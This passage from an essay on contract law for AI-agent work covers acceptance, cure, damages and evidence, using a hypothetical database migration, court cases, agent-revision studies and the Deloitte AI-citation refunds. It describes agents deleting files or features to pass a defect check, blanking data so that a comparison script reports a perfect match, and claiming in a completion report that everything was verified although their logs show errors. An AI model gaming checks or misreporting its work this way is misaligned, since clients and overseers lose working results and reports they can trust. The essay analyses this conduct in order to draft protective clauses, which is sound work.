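If Article 2 applies, the client is probably too late to reject. It had time to inspect, said nothing and ran its business on the database. It could try to revoke its acceptance, because the provider's assurance that there was nothing left to check helped persuade it to accept. The provider would reply that the client should have counted the records on the first day. That is a fair point against a business client, but the provider's own assurance weakens it.

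The client would still have to show that the missing records substantially impair the database's value to it. As with material breach, that depends on who the missing customers are. The provider could also argue that the database has substantially changed, because the client's staff have added three weeks of orders. And if the client has deleted the old database, it can't stop using the new one.

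The client may do better to keep the database and claim compensation. It should write to the provider that day, listing the missing customer numbers and mentioning the library if it has noticed that problem too. It also has to prove that the records were missing on delivery, since the provider may suggest that someone at the client's firm deleted them. An untouched copy of the delivered database or the agent's log would settle this.

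A court that treated the migration as a service would probably be less strict about the three weeks. George Kent also learned of the defect in his house months after moving in, and he lost because the wrong pipe was a trivial fault, not because he had complained late. But a client that knew about the gap and carried on without complaining might have given up its right to insist on the full count as a condition of payment.

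### An acceptance procedure

The parties could have avoided most of this by adding five clauses to the improved order:

> 8. The client has ten working days to test the work, starting when it has the script, the data, the report and the comparison script's full output. Using the new database during this period does not count as acceptance. Until six months after acceptance, the client will keep the old database and the provider will keep an unaltered copy of what it delivered.
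> 9. The client will rerun the comparison script. A person will also choose 100 customers at random from the old database and check their records in the new one.
> 10. The client will report defects in writing within the test period, saying what it found and where. It may accept or reject the migrated database, the script and the report separately.
> 11. The client accepts if its operations manager says so in writing, or if it stays silent for three working days after the provider reminds it that the test period has ended. Approval by software does not count.
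> 12. Acceptance does not cover a defect that the checks in clause 9 would not have revealed, or one that the completion report said did not exist. The client must report such a defect within ten working days of finding it, and no later than six months after acceptance.

The sample has to come from the old database, because customers missing from the new one can't be picked from it. With 3 percent missing, a random sample of 100 from the old database has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing customer (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only three customers were missing, the chance would be about 3 percent, so the client also needs the full comparison. The person checks for errors the script can't find, such as two different customers with the same name whom the agent merged during cleaning.

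Checking a sample of 100 records might take half a day, which seems worthwhile for a $2,000 migration that the whole firm will depend on. For a $50 job, the client could skip the sample and keep the automatic comparison, the reminder and the right to report hidden defects.

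## Giving the agent a chance to correct its work

Clauses 8 to 12 let the client test the migration and reject it, but they don't settle whether the provider may then fix it and deliver it again. Lawyers call this second chance "cure". It could be worth the whole $2,000 to the provider, because its agent might need only a few minutes to import 300 missing records.

### Cure before and after the deadline

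Section 2-508 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives a seller a strong right to cure (correct) a faulty delivery before the deadline and a weaker one afterwards. Under New York's version, *Cure by Seller of Improper Tender or Delivery*, if the buyer rejects the goods before the deadline, the seller can notify the buyer that it will cure and then deliver conforming goods by the deadline. The seller does not need an excuse for the faulty first delivery.

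After the deadline, the seller gets a further reasonable time to correct the delivery only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer would accept the original goods, with or without a price allowance. This rule protects sellers from a surprise rejection, according to the official comments reproduced by the D.C. Council. According to a comment published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, a seller that knew about the defect qualifies if it had a reason, such as trade custom or the buyer's past conduct, to expect acceptance. A seller that didn't know also qualifies if a reasonably prudent seller wouldn't have known either. In *T.W. Oil v. Consolidated Edison* (1982), the New York Court of Appeals allowed a late cure by a seller that had not known its fuel oil contained too much sulphur.

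The original order for the migration has no delivery date, so a court would have to supply a reasonable one. If that date has passed, the provider will struggle to justify a late cure for the missing records, because a prudent provider would have counted the records. The provider has a better argument about the library if the client accepted substitutes on earlier jobs. If the court treats the migration as a service, section 2-508 doesn't apply, though the likelihood of cure still affects whether the breach is material.

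### Repairs that a buyer can refuse

In February 1967, Alfred Smith's new Chevrolet stalled less than a mile from the showroom, and soon it could only crawl in low gear. Smith stopped his cheque that evening and cancelled the sale. The dealer towed the car away, replaced its defective transmission with one from a car on the showroom floor, and sued when Smith refused to take it back. In *Zabriskie Chevrolet, Inc. v. Smith* (1968), the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled for Smith and ordered the dealer to return his $124 deposit.

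The dealer had no reasonable grounds to expect acceptance. Its inspection schedule listed more than 70 items, including the transmission and a road test, so it knew or should have known about the defect. A provider whose agent claims to have verified everything has a similar problem. If the agent ran the checks, the provider should have known about the missing records, and if it didn't, the provider had little basis for expecting the client to accept the work.

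The court also held that the right to cure is not "limitless". Smith had agreed to buy a new car with factory parts, not one with a transmission "of unknown lineage". The court added that for most people, a new car's value includes peace of mind, which a repair may not restore once their faith in the car is shaken. A Tennessee court opinion cites a similar test for revoking acceptance, under which a defect substantially impairs a product's value if it shakes the buyer's faith in it.

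A client that finds 300 records missing may well lose faith in the other 9,700. But it can compare every record with the old database, and a clean result should restore much of its confidence. Smith couldn't inspect every part of his car this way. The argument about shaken faith is stronger for mistakes that a script can't detect, such as merging two customers who share a name.

The United Nations sales convention, which covers many cross-border business sales, takes a different approach. Article 37 lets a seller that delivered early correct defects before the delivery date. Article 48 lets the seller correct them after that date at its own expense. Lookofsky calls this a more limited right in *Seller's Right to Cure After the Delivery Date*. The seller must make the correction without unreasonable delay or inconvenience to the buyer, according to the text in UNCITRAL's digest of cases. The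 right is also subject to article 49, which lets a buyer end the contract for a fundamental breach.

Article 48 applies whether or not the seller expected the buyer to accept the goods. That seems sensible for agent work, where a correction often costs the provider little but can disrupt the client's business. A client would probably care more about having to close its order desk for a day than about what the provider had expected.

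### Evaluations that allow one attempt

Many evaluations give an agent no chance to correct its work. For example, METR (2026) recruited maintainers to judge each code change as the agent first submitted it. A score from a single attempt estimates how often a client could use the first delivery, but not how often a client willing to give feedback would eventually get usable work, or how much checking the client would have to do to get it.

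Human work often needs revision too. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 54.9 percent of agents' code changes and 58.5 percent of people's needed no revision. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) presents a benchmark of real code reviews that took at least two rounds and averaged 3.8.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) comes closer to a contract with a right to cure. It tests 12 models on 61 tasks and, in one scenario, allows up to two corrective revisions per stage. One of its measures gives less credit for late success and none for a stage the agent leaves incomplete.

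A single attempt is still the right test when nobody will check the work before it takes effect. An agent that sends payments without review, for example, can't rely on a second try.

### How much feedback helps

Anthropic's outcomes feature has a separate grader return work to the agent with comments. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, the feature raised the success rate by as much as 10 points compared with an ordinary prompting loop and helped most on difficult tasks. Success improved by 8.4 percent on Word documents and 10.1 percent on PowerPoint files. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or the starting success rates.

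*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes one such job. An agent had to write a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, including a charging company's profit or loss taken from its official annual or quarterly report. The agent first cited a news article, then a press release filed with the US securities regulator. The grader rejected both, and the third version passed. The job took about 13 minutes. If the rubric had required only a source on the regulator's website, the press release would have passed.

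In a study by the freelance platform Upwork, AI agents that retried failed jobs after human feedback passed between 18 and 23 percent of them. The study, *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gave three agents 322 simple jobs that clients had once paid freelancers to do. Experts graded the results and explained which criteria each one had failed. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8 percent of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9 percent and GPT-5 19.6 percent. One round of feedback raised these rates to 51.2, 32.3 and 33.5 percent. All three models are now more than a year old.

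An agent is more likely to fix its work when the feedback explains what is wrong. In one test in *SWE-Review*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, revised code resolved the problem 3 percent of the time with no review, 8 percent when the agent learned only the verdict, and 21 percent when it received a diagnosis. But according to *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9 percent of rejected changes have no explicit feedback from a reviewer.

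The largest gains came from telling agents where the defects were. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed code changes. Most of the defects broke project rules that weren't evident from the code. Three Claude models tried to repair each change, either without help or with findings from an automatic checker that located each violation and stated what the repair should achieve. With the findings, the share of attempts that fixed every defect, compiled and kept the new feature rose from 26 to 69 percent for Haiku 4.5, from 46 to 90 percent for Sonnet 5.5, and from 45 to 93 percent for Fable 5.1.

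Sonnet with the checker therefore repaired twice as many defects as Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost. But Wynter's company sells the checker, and the checker had rules covering all 31 defects. A client can't expect to find every defect so easily.

Later rounds of feedback may add much less than the first. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write and revise reports on 50 research questions. Asking the agents to reflect on their own work barely changed their scores. One round of outside feedback raised scores by 8 to 15 points, and the agents met 35 to 40 percent of the criteria they had previously failed. After a second round, one agent gained another 4 points, one gained about 1, and one lost 5.

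### A model of repeated delivery

Suppose an agent's first delivery conforms to the order with probability 0.5, and each revision repairs a defective delivery with probability 0.4. The grader always passes conforming work but passes defective work with probability 0.2. The agent revises only what the grader rejects.

With one delivery, the client accepts good work 50 percent of the time and defective work 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent of the time. The other 40 percent goes back to the agent. On the second delivery, the agent has repaired 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of all jobs, and the grader wrongly passes another 0.24 × 0.2 = 4.8 percent. A third delivery adds 7.7 percent good and 2.3 percent defective work. The table shows these totals and how they change when we vary one assumption at a time.

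| Arrangement | Good work accepted | Defective work accepted | Nothing accepted | Defective share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One delivery | 50% | 10% | 40% | 17% |
| Up to three deliveries | 74% | 17% | 9% | 19% |
| No limit on deliveries | 81% | 19% | 0% | 19% |
| Up to three, repair rate 0.6 | 82% | 14% | 4% | 15% |
| Up to three, grader passes 5% of defective work | 80% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
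| Up to three, grader passes 60% of defective work | 60% | 39% | 1% | 39% |

Letting the agent revise its work makes the client much more likely to get good work, but it also makes accepted work slightly more likely to be defective. According to *Odds Law* (2026), passing a grader multiplies the odds that work is good by the chance that good work passes divided by the chance that bad work passes. Here the grader passes all good work and 20 percent of bad work, so the odds are multiplied by 5. A first delivery has even odds of being good, and passing raises them to 5 to 1, so one in six accepted first deliveries is defective. A revision starts with odds of only 2 to 3, because the agent has already failed at least once. Passing raises them to 10 to 3, so three in 13 accepted revisions, or 23 percent, are defective.

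A false pass from the grader ends the process, so no later round can repair the defect. Raising the repair rate from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces defective acceptances only from 17 to 14 percent, while cutting the share of defective work that the grader wrongly passes from 20 to 5 percent reduces them to 5 percent. A provider worried about hidden defects should therefore improve the grader before adding more revisions. Nowicki and Bhat give similar advice, reasoning that a grader that is too strict causes an extra round, while a lenient one accepts the bad version.

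Real graders can be much worse than the one in the model. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), AI reviewers examined 55 code changes that looked plausible but were wrong, and accepted them in 290 of 495 reviews (59 percent). That is close to the figure in the last row of the table. Ordinary defects may be easier to spot than these.

In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) measured a checking loop in a commercial spreadsheet-editing agent built by Dastidar's own company. The loop caught about 20 percent of the failures and fixed about 75 percent of those, so it rescued roughly 15 percent, compared with 32 percent (0.8 × 0.4) for the first revision in the model. Dastidar's loop rescued six tasks out of 400, but only two when the same AI model did both the editing and the checking.

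The model also assumes that revision never damages good work and that the grader is equally careful each time. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested AI systems on questions about medical images, with a fresh AI checker judging the answer in each of five rounds. The checkers wrongly passed between 76 and 98.5 percent of the initially incorrect answers at least once, and final accuracy fell for five of the six systems. Those checkers had no outside evidence to consult, unlike a script that counts records.

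### How corrections go wrong

An agent can satisfy a complaint without fixing the problem. Working alone, Fable removed the new feature in 44 of Wynter's 125 attempts, usually by deleting the file that contained the defect. A grader that checked only for the defect would have counted these as successes. The checker normally reported deletions too, and when Wynter turned that reporting off, Sonnet's deletions rose from 2 to 29. Even with the reporting on, some repairs kept the file but deleted the behaviour that had broken the rule.

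The migration agent could do something similar. Clause 1 compares each field with the cleaned data, which the agent itself produces. If the agent can't import some telephone numbers, it could blank them in both the cleaned data and the new database and get a perfect match. The person who checks 100 customers against the old database under clause 9 might notice this, but only if someone repeats the check after the correction.

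Agents also damage parts of the work that nobody complained about. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), five research agents made over 90 percent of the changes that simulated users requested. But when the feedback concerned content, they damaged an average of 31 percent of what their reports had previously covered. Over four rounds, some agents undid their own earlier corrections.

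Agents did less damage when they received several requests at once, which gives a client a practical reason to report all the defects together, as section 2-605 already encourages. Using a separate model only to revise the report also cut the rate of damage, from about 30 to 11 percent for one agent and from 26 to 10 percent for another.

Good work is at risk too if the grader rejects it by mistake. According to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), if a tenth of programs were defective, about 35 percent of rejections by AI reviewers that also proposed fixes would concern correct code. Dastidar gives a condition for when a round of checking helps:

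(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

Here p is the chance that the work is already good, c the chance that the grader catches a defect, and r the chance that the agent then fixes it. f is the chance that the grader rejects good work, and b the chance that the agent then breaks it. Suppose 90 percent of deliveries are good, the grader catches 80 percent of defects, and the agent fixes 40 percent of those. If the grader also rejects 20 percent of the good deliveries, the round does more harm than good once the agent breaks more than about 18 percent of those rejected good deliveries.

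Cure can also leave the client doing unpaid testing, finding defects one round at a time, if the provider corrects only what the client lists. One of Wynter's changes broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five attempts, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired all four every time without the checker.

Some corrections come after the work has been accepted. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5 percent of 4,505 agent-written changes needed a verified follow-up fix within 30 days of being merged. In a comparison with human-written changes, the adjusted rates were 3.3 percent for agents and 2.1 percent for people.

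### How many rounds to allow

The client should allow another round only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a repaired migration would be worth $1,000 more to the client than going elsewhere, a defect that slips through would cost $3,000, and each recheck costs $100. With the model's original grader, another round has an expected value of

0.4 × $1,000 − 0.12 × $3,000 − $100 = −$60

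The client should stop. If the grader passed only 5 percent of defective work, the chance of accepting a defect would fall from 0.12 to 0.03, and the round would be worth $210.

Few clients know these probabilities, so a contract should use a simpler rule. One correction is a reasonable default, because the first round of feedback usually helps most. The provider should get a second only if the first fixed most of the reported defects and broke nothing else. Any further round should require the client's agreement. Yi and colleagues set similar limits. Their procedure stops at a maximum number of rounds or a cost limit, and can also stop when the score does not improve.

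These limits apply to deliveries that the client has to inspect. Before the first delivery, the provider can let its agent revise the work any number of times at the provider's expense. But the provider should hold back one check that the agent doesn't use while revising, as it would when training the agent.

The provider should normally pay for both the correction and the repeat inspection. Otherwise it has little reason to find defects itself, because its agent's time is cheap compared with that of the client's staff. The client should pay if its own order or test caused the problem, or if it could have reported the defect earlier but chose not to.

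### Correcting the migration

The parties could add four clauses to the improved order:

> 13. If the client reports defects, the provider may correct them within five working days, and the client then has five working days to repeat its checks. The provider may make a second correction only if the first fixed most of the reported defects and caused no new ones. Any further correction needs the client's written agreement.
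> 14. The provider will look for other instances of each reported defect, list everything it changed, and rerun every check this order requires. Removing data, a feature or a check does not count as a correction unless the client agrees.
> 15. The provider pays for corrections and for the client's repeat checks, at $60 an hour. The client pays if its instructions or test caused the defect, or if it could reasonably have reported the defect earlier.
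> 16. The provider has no right to correct a defect that appeared in its log but that it denied in its completion report. If the work still fails clause 1 after the last correction, the client may end the order.

Suppose the client reports the missing records and the wrong library together. The agent rewrites the script with Library A and imports 290 of the 300 records, and the comparison script finds no new mismatches. The provider is then entitled to a second correction for the last ten. If the agent had imported all 300 but overwritten 400 customers' new addresses, the provider would need the client's permission to try again.

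Repeating the half-day sample would cost the provider about $240 each time, or 12 percent of its price, which gives it a good reason to check carefully before delivering again.

Clause 16 could remove the right to cure altogether. If the log recorded 300 rejected rows and the agent still reported that it had verified everything, the client could refuse even the first correction. The client might allow one anyway, since importing the records is probably quicker than hiring someone else. But it could insist that someone outside the provider's firm check the result.

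## Working out what partial or defective work is worth

If the last correction fails, the client may still want to keep a database with 9,700 good records. The two sides then have to agree how much of the $2,000 the client owes. A provider that has substantially performed is entitled to the price less an allowance for the defects, but courts calculate that allowance in more than one way.

### Two measures of the same loss

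The cost of completion is the reasonable cost of bringing the work into line with the contract. The difference in value is how much less the work is worth as delivered than it would have been as promised. Both are meant to put the injured party, as far as money can, where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The two amounts are often similar. For example, a house without a front door is worth less by roughly the price of fitting one. They diverge when correcting the work is expensive and adds very little value.

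Section 348 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* covers this problem in construction. An owner who can prove the loss in value can claim that amount. If the proof is too uncertain, the owner can claim either the drop in the property's market price or the reasonable cost of completing or correcting the work, unless that cost is clearly disproportionate to the probable loss in value to the owner. Value to the owner would matter for the migration, because a script that moves one firm's records has no market price.

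### Gravel, coal and a swimming pool

In *Groves v. John Wunder Co.* (1939), a company leased land to dig out sand and gravel and promised to leave the surface at an even grade, but left it uneven. Grading the land would have cost more than $60,000, and the graded land would have been worth only $12,160. The trial judge based damages on the lower figure. The Minnesota Supreme Court ordered a new trial with damages based on the cost of the grading, partly because the company had broken its promise on purpose.

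In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co.* (1962), the Oklahoma Supreme Court reached the opposite result on similar facts. A mining company leased a couple's farm for strip mining and promised to restore the land afterwards, but did not. Restoration would have cost about $29,000 and raised the farm's value by $300. A jury awarded $5,000, which matched neither measure, and the court cut the award to $300.

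Each result has a drawback. The gravel company's landlord could have kept the $60,000 and left the land as it was. The mining company had to pay only $300 after saving about $29,000 by breaking its promise.

The House of Lords took a middle course in *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995). Stephen Forsyth ordered a swimming pool with a maximum depth of 7 feet 6 inches. The finished pool was 6 feet 9 inches at its deepest and only 6 feet where people would dive. The trial judge found that it was safe for diving and worth no less than the pool Forsyth had ordered. The only practical way to deepen it was to demolish it and build another for £21,560. That was more than the pool's original price, which was £17,797.40 according to the case summary *Damages on Construction not as Agreed*. The whole project, including a building to enclose the pool, cost about £70,000.

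The judge doubted that Forsyth would rebuild, and awarded him £2,500 for "loss of amenity", meaning lost enjoyment. The Court of Appeal raised this to the full £21,560, and the House of Lords restored the £2,500.

Forsyth's lawyer had argued that his client had suffered a real loss and that, because the pool's value had not fallen, the rebuilding cost was the only measure left. Lord Bridge objected that this took a loss nobody could measure in money and measured it with a bill that Forsyth had not paid and would not pay. Lord Jauncey added that Forsyth would end up with both a usable pool and the price of a new one.

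Lord Mustill thought that awarding nothing would be just as wrong, because a builder could then ignore any instruction that did not affect the resale price. People often want things for their own comfort or taste, and he held that the law should compensate them for losing this "consumer surplus", even if a judge can only estimate it. But the builder had not challenged the amount in the House of Lords, so the case gives little guidance on how to set one.

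| Case | Cost of completion | Difference in value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Groves* | Over $60,000 | At most $12,160 | New trial, using the cost of completion |
| *Peevyhouse* | About $29,000 | $300 | $300 |
| *Ruxley* | £21,560 | Nothing | £2,500 |

*Ruxley* probably wouldn't help the client in the library commission. Lord Mustill expected that where a contract has a purely commercial purpose, the loss will very often be only financial. A firm that simply prefers Library A has not lost the kind of personal enjoyment that the owner of a swimming pool can lose.

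The Lords also quoted a building-law textbook that lists another possible measure, the amount the builder saved by doing cheaper work than it had promised. They did not use it, but it could help with agent work. Suppose a provider promises that an engineer will review every record, skips the review, and happens to deliver perfect data. The client has nothing to repair, and its database is worth as much as if the review had been done. The wages the provider saved may be the only sensible estimate of what the client paid for and did not get.

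### Payment for an unfinished job

Both measures are for a worker who has earned the price but should lose part of it. A worker who stops halfway has not earned the price, and under English law he may be paid nothing. e-lawresources' *Sumpter v Hedges* summarises an 1898 case in which a builder agreed to put up two houses and stables for £565, payable on completion. He ran out of money after doing work worth £333, and the owner finished the buildings himself. The Court of Appeal gave the builder nothing for that work, because the half-finished buildings stood on the owner's land and he had no real choice about accepting them. If the owner spent only the remaining £232 on finishing them, he got £565 worth of building for less than half the price.

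The court's reason is weaker for digital work, because the client can delete the files. If it uses half a migration instead, it has more clearly chosen to accept the work, and so to pay a reasonable sum for it.

American law is more generous to the worker. Section 374 of the Restatement lets a party that broke the contract claim restitution, which is payment for the benefit it provided, minus any loss the breach caused. Suppose the provider abandons the migration halfway and the client pays someone else $1,300 to finish it. The client gets a $2,000 job for $1,300, so it owes the provider up to $700. If the delay also cost the client $200, it owes up to $500.

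The United Nations sales convention uses a proportion instead. Under article 50, a buyer that receives goods that don't conform to the contract can reduce the price, or recover the excess if it has already paid:

reduced price = contract price × (value of the goods as delivered / value that conforming goods would have had)

Both values are measured at the time of delivery. Suppose a conforming migration would have been worth $3,000 and the defective one is worth $2,700. Under article 50, the client pays 90 percent of the $2,000 price, or $1,800. If it were instead compensated for the difference in value, it would deduct the full $300 and pay $1,700. If prices for such work had fallen, so that a conforming migration was worth $1,000 and the defective one $900, the client would still pay $1,800 under article 50 but would pay $1,900 if compensated for the difference in value. This could matter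 for agent work, because a newer model may lower the market price between the order and the delivery.

The convention covers sales of goods, so it probably doesn't apply to the migration. The parties could still copy the formula, but they would have to estimate what the database is worth, not just use the share of records that arrived.

### What the client owes for the migration

Suppose that under the original order, replacing the library would cost $600 and make the script no more useful to the client. The cost is far out of proportion to the benefit, so the client deducts nothing for the library, just as George Kent got no allowance for his pipe. The client does need the 300 records, and recovering them would cost $150, so it deducts $150 and owes $1,850.

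The substitute library could cost the provider more if the client's programmers did not know it. If they needed ten extra hours to maintain the script, at $60 an hour, the library would cost the client $600. Replacing it would then be a proportionate repair, and the client would owe $1,250.

Suppose instead that the missing records belong to the client's largest customers. For three weeks the sales staff can't see those accounts, and some of the customers take their orders elsewhere. If the client loses $2,700 in profit, spending $150 to fix the records won't recover that profit. The total loss is $2,850, so the client owes nothing and the provider owes the client $850.

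The client would have to prove the lost profit with reasonable certainty and show that the provider could have foreseen the loss when they made the contract. Foreseeability should be easy to show, since a company that moves a customer database knows that its client sells to those customers. The client also has to take reasonable steps to limit its loss. If it discovers the gap and then waits a month before spending $150 to close it, it can't recover the profit on orders it lost that month.

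### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

The best-documented settlement so far concerns a report that consultants wrote with some help from AI, not a job that an agent did alone. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

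Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August a journalist told the department that an academic had found references to nonexistent works. Two were attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed they were not real. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to format citations and summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors.

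The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the price. It said that this payment had depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the money. In a letter of apology that October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review processes.

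By then Deloitte had reissued the report. It had corrected the footnotes and reference list, revised the summary of the court case, edited the text for clarity, and added a note on the AI tool that the department had approved for analysing computer code. It left the findings and recommendations unchanged.

The amount of the refund came from the payment schedule, and the department argued that Deloitte had not met the condition for the last payment. The refund doesn't look like the cost of completion, since Deloitte made the corrections itself, and there is no sign that anyone calculated what the flawed report was worth. The settlement's effect most resembles a price reduction, because the department kept the work and paid less for it. But the department did better than a buyer would under article 50, which rules out a reduction if the seller has fixed the defect.

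The Australian Greens complained in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) that the refund was less than a quarter of the price. The department had bought an independent assurance review, and much of the value of such a review depends on other people believing it. The department warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine the credibility of the analysis. A refund of A$97,587 seems generous if the only loss was a set of bad footnotes, but correcting them doesn't necessarily restore credibility, so the errors may have reduced the review's value by more than that.

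### Two later disputes

Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte Canada about C$1.6 million for a health-care workforce plan. The plan cited sources that appeared not to exist. The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) reports that the province was "reviewing options related to compensation" in March 2026. Deloitte said it had used AI only for a small number of citations, which it had corrected, and that it stood by its recommendations. The 2023 contract did not mention AI.

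The province has since changed its standard terms. *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (Brake, 2026) describes a form on which suppliers must declare every intended use of AI. The form lets the province assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. These terms would help a client discover a problem but do not set a price for defective work. The province's professional body for accountants was investigating Deloitte in March, but in August *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reported that the body could not do so. A client that wants money back will probably have to rely on its contract.

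In Wellington, New Zealand, errors affected the main finding of a NZ$435,000 Deloitte report, which had concluded that the city council employed 330 people too many. According to RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026), Deloitte had counted some current employees again as vacant posts and had treated part-time staff as earning full-time salaries. Council papers gave a more accurate figure of 284, before allowing for other possible mistakes. The mayor said AI wrote large parts of the report but did not say which, and nobody has shown that AI caused these errors. Deloitte stands by its conclusions, and RNZ does not report any refund.

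The cost of correcting the report would be a very poor measure of the harm the error could cause. Replacing 330 with 284 takes seconds, and even redoing the analysis might cost only a small part of the fee, but a council that had acted on the first figure could have cut 46 more jobs than the corrected count supported.

### When an agent can repair the work cheaply

*Groves*, *Peevyhouse* and *Ruxley* were difficult because moving earth and rebuilding a pool are expensive. If an agent could rewrite the import script with Library A for $20, few courts would call the cost disproportionate, even if the client gained little. Cheap repairs would therefore make it worthwhile to enforce more of a client's preferences. The cost is also easy to prove, because the client can get a quote or have another agent do the work. The cost of completion seems the natural starting point for valuing most defects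 in agent work.

But the price of running an agent is only part of that cost. Repeating the half-day check of 100 customers after the import would add $240, which is more than the $150 repair. If the client can reasonably insist on the check, it owes $1,610 instead of $1,850. The cost should also be based on what the client would reasonably have to pay rather than what the provider would have spent, because a new contractor may need hours to learn a system that the original provider already knows.

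Charging the provider for the recheck, as clause 15 does, can also give the provider a reason to test its work before delivery. Suppose the provider could find the missing records by spending $100 on a check before delivery, and the client would notice the gap only half the time. If the provider pays only for the $150 repair, skipping the check costs it $75 on average, so delivering untested work saves it money. If it also pays for the client's $240 recheck, skipping the check costs it $195 on average, so testing is cheaper.

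Harm that happens before anyone finds the defect is harder to price in advance, but the parties can agree who bears it and up to what limit. Such limits are common. Deloitte's letters to the department, for example, state that a professional standards scheme limits the firm's liability.

The improved order doesn't yet say what the client owes if it decides to keep an incomplete database. Three more clauses would settle this:

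> 17. If the client keeps a database that fails clause 1, including one handed over as partial under clause 4, it owes $2,000 less the reasonable cost of importing the missing records and repeating the checks.
> 18. If the provider used another library without approval and the client keeps the script, the client may deduct $200, which is the parties' estimate of the extra cost of maintaining it.
> 19. If the client acts promptly after finding a defect, the provider also pays for profit the client loses because of it, up to $10,000. The limit does not apply to a defect that was recorded in the provider's log but denied in the completion report.

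Clause 18 addresses Lord Mustill's worry about promises that a builder can break without paying anything. Without it, the provider could ignore the approval procedure in clause 2 whenever the substitute worked equally well. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because American courts refuse to enforce a penalty. They would probably treat a $2,000 deduction for an equivalent library as a penalty.

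Under these clauses, a client that lost no business and kept the defective migration would deduct $150 for the records, $240 for the checks and $200 for the library, and would owe $1,410. If the client thought that was too much for an incomplete database, it could end the order under clause 16, delete the files and pay nothing.

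## Resolving disputes over delivery

The client and the provider can use clauses 17 to 19 to price the defective migration only if they agree on the facts. If the provider insists that all 10,000 records arrived and that someone at the client's firm deleted 300 of them, somebody has to establish what the provider promised and what it delivered. The result may depend on which side has to prove its case and who decides.

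### Evidence and the burden of proof

In a civil case, the party making a claim normally has to show that its version of events is more likely than not. A provider that sues for an unpaid $2,000 must prove that it did the work, or came close enough. Once the client accepts the work, the burden can move to the client, as it does under Article 2. The provider then no longer has to show that the records were in the database, as it would if the client had found the gap and rejected the database on the first day, and a client that finds the gap three weeks after accepting has to show that they were missing.

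Agents usually leave more records than human workers do, but each record proves something fairly narrow.

| Record | What it can help prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The order, and the provider's instructions to the agent | What the provider promised, and whether it passed on every requirement | That the agent followed the instructions |
| The agent's log | Which commands ran, and which errors appeared | Much at all, if the provider could have edited it |
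| Saved versions of the files | What the provider delivered, and whether anyone has changed it since | That the delivered version met the order |
| Test results | That one version passed one test at one time | That the test checked what the order required |
| An approval | That someone using a particular account approved the work | That the work was complete, or that a person looked at it |

The argument about deleted records is easy to settle if both sides recorded a hash of the database on delivery. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. A copy with the same hash is therefore the delivered version, and anyone can count its records. The hash can't show whether the 300 customers should have been included. The parties need the order and the old database to check that.

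Sometimes the two sides disagree about the terms themselves, especially if the client's own agent placed the order. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent agreed to before a purchase and halts riskier choices until a person approves them.

An approved payment doesn't prove that the work was good. In *SoK*, a survey of systems through which agents hire and pay each other, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that the same record of an approved payment can accompany good work or bad. They also examined public reviews in ERC-8004, a registry of agents' identities and reputations. Of the 219 reviews they could read, two contained a structured reference to a payment, and none identified a job in the fields they searched. A client choosing a provider from such reviews can't tell whether most of the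 reviewers bought anything.

### How an ERC-8183 job works

Some developers would rather have software hold the client's payment until an evaluator decides who gets it, so that neither side has to sue. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The client pays into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold and transfer digital money. The evaluator can be a person, another program or the client itself.

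1. The client creates a job with a description, an evaluator and an expiry time. The job is "Open", and the client can still cancel it.
2. The two sides set a price, and the client pays it into escrow. The job is now "Funded", and the client can't withdraw the money on its own.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash. The job becomes "Submitted".
4. The evaluator marks the job "Completed", which pays the provider the full price less any fees, or "Rejected", which refunds the client in full.
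5. If the expiry time passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a full refund, and the job becomes "Expired".

The provider gets the full price or nothing, like the seaman who never finished the voyage back to Altona. A court could award the price less $150, but the smart contract can't. A rejected job can't return to an earlier state, so the provider can't cure defects, and there is no appeal. An evaluator that ignores good work harms the provider as much as one that rejects it. This is the opposite of deemed acceptance, under which silence helps the supplier.

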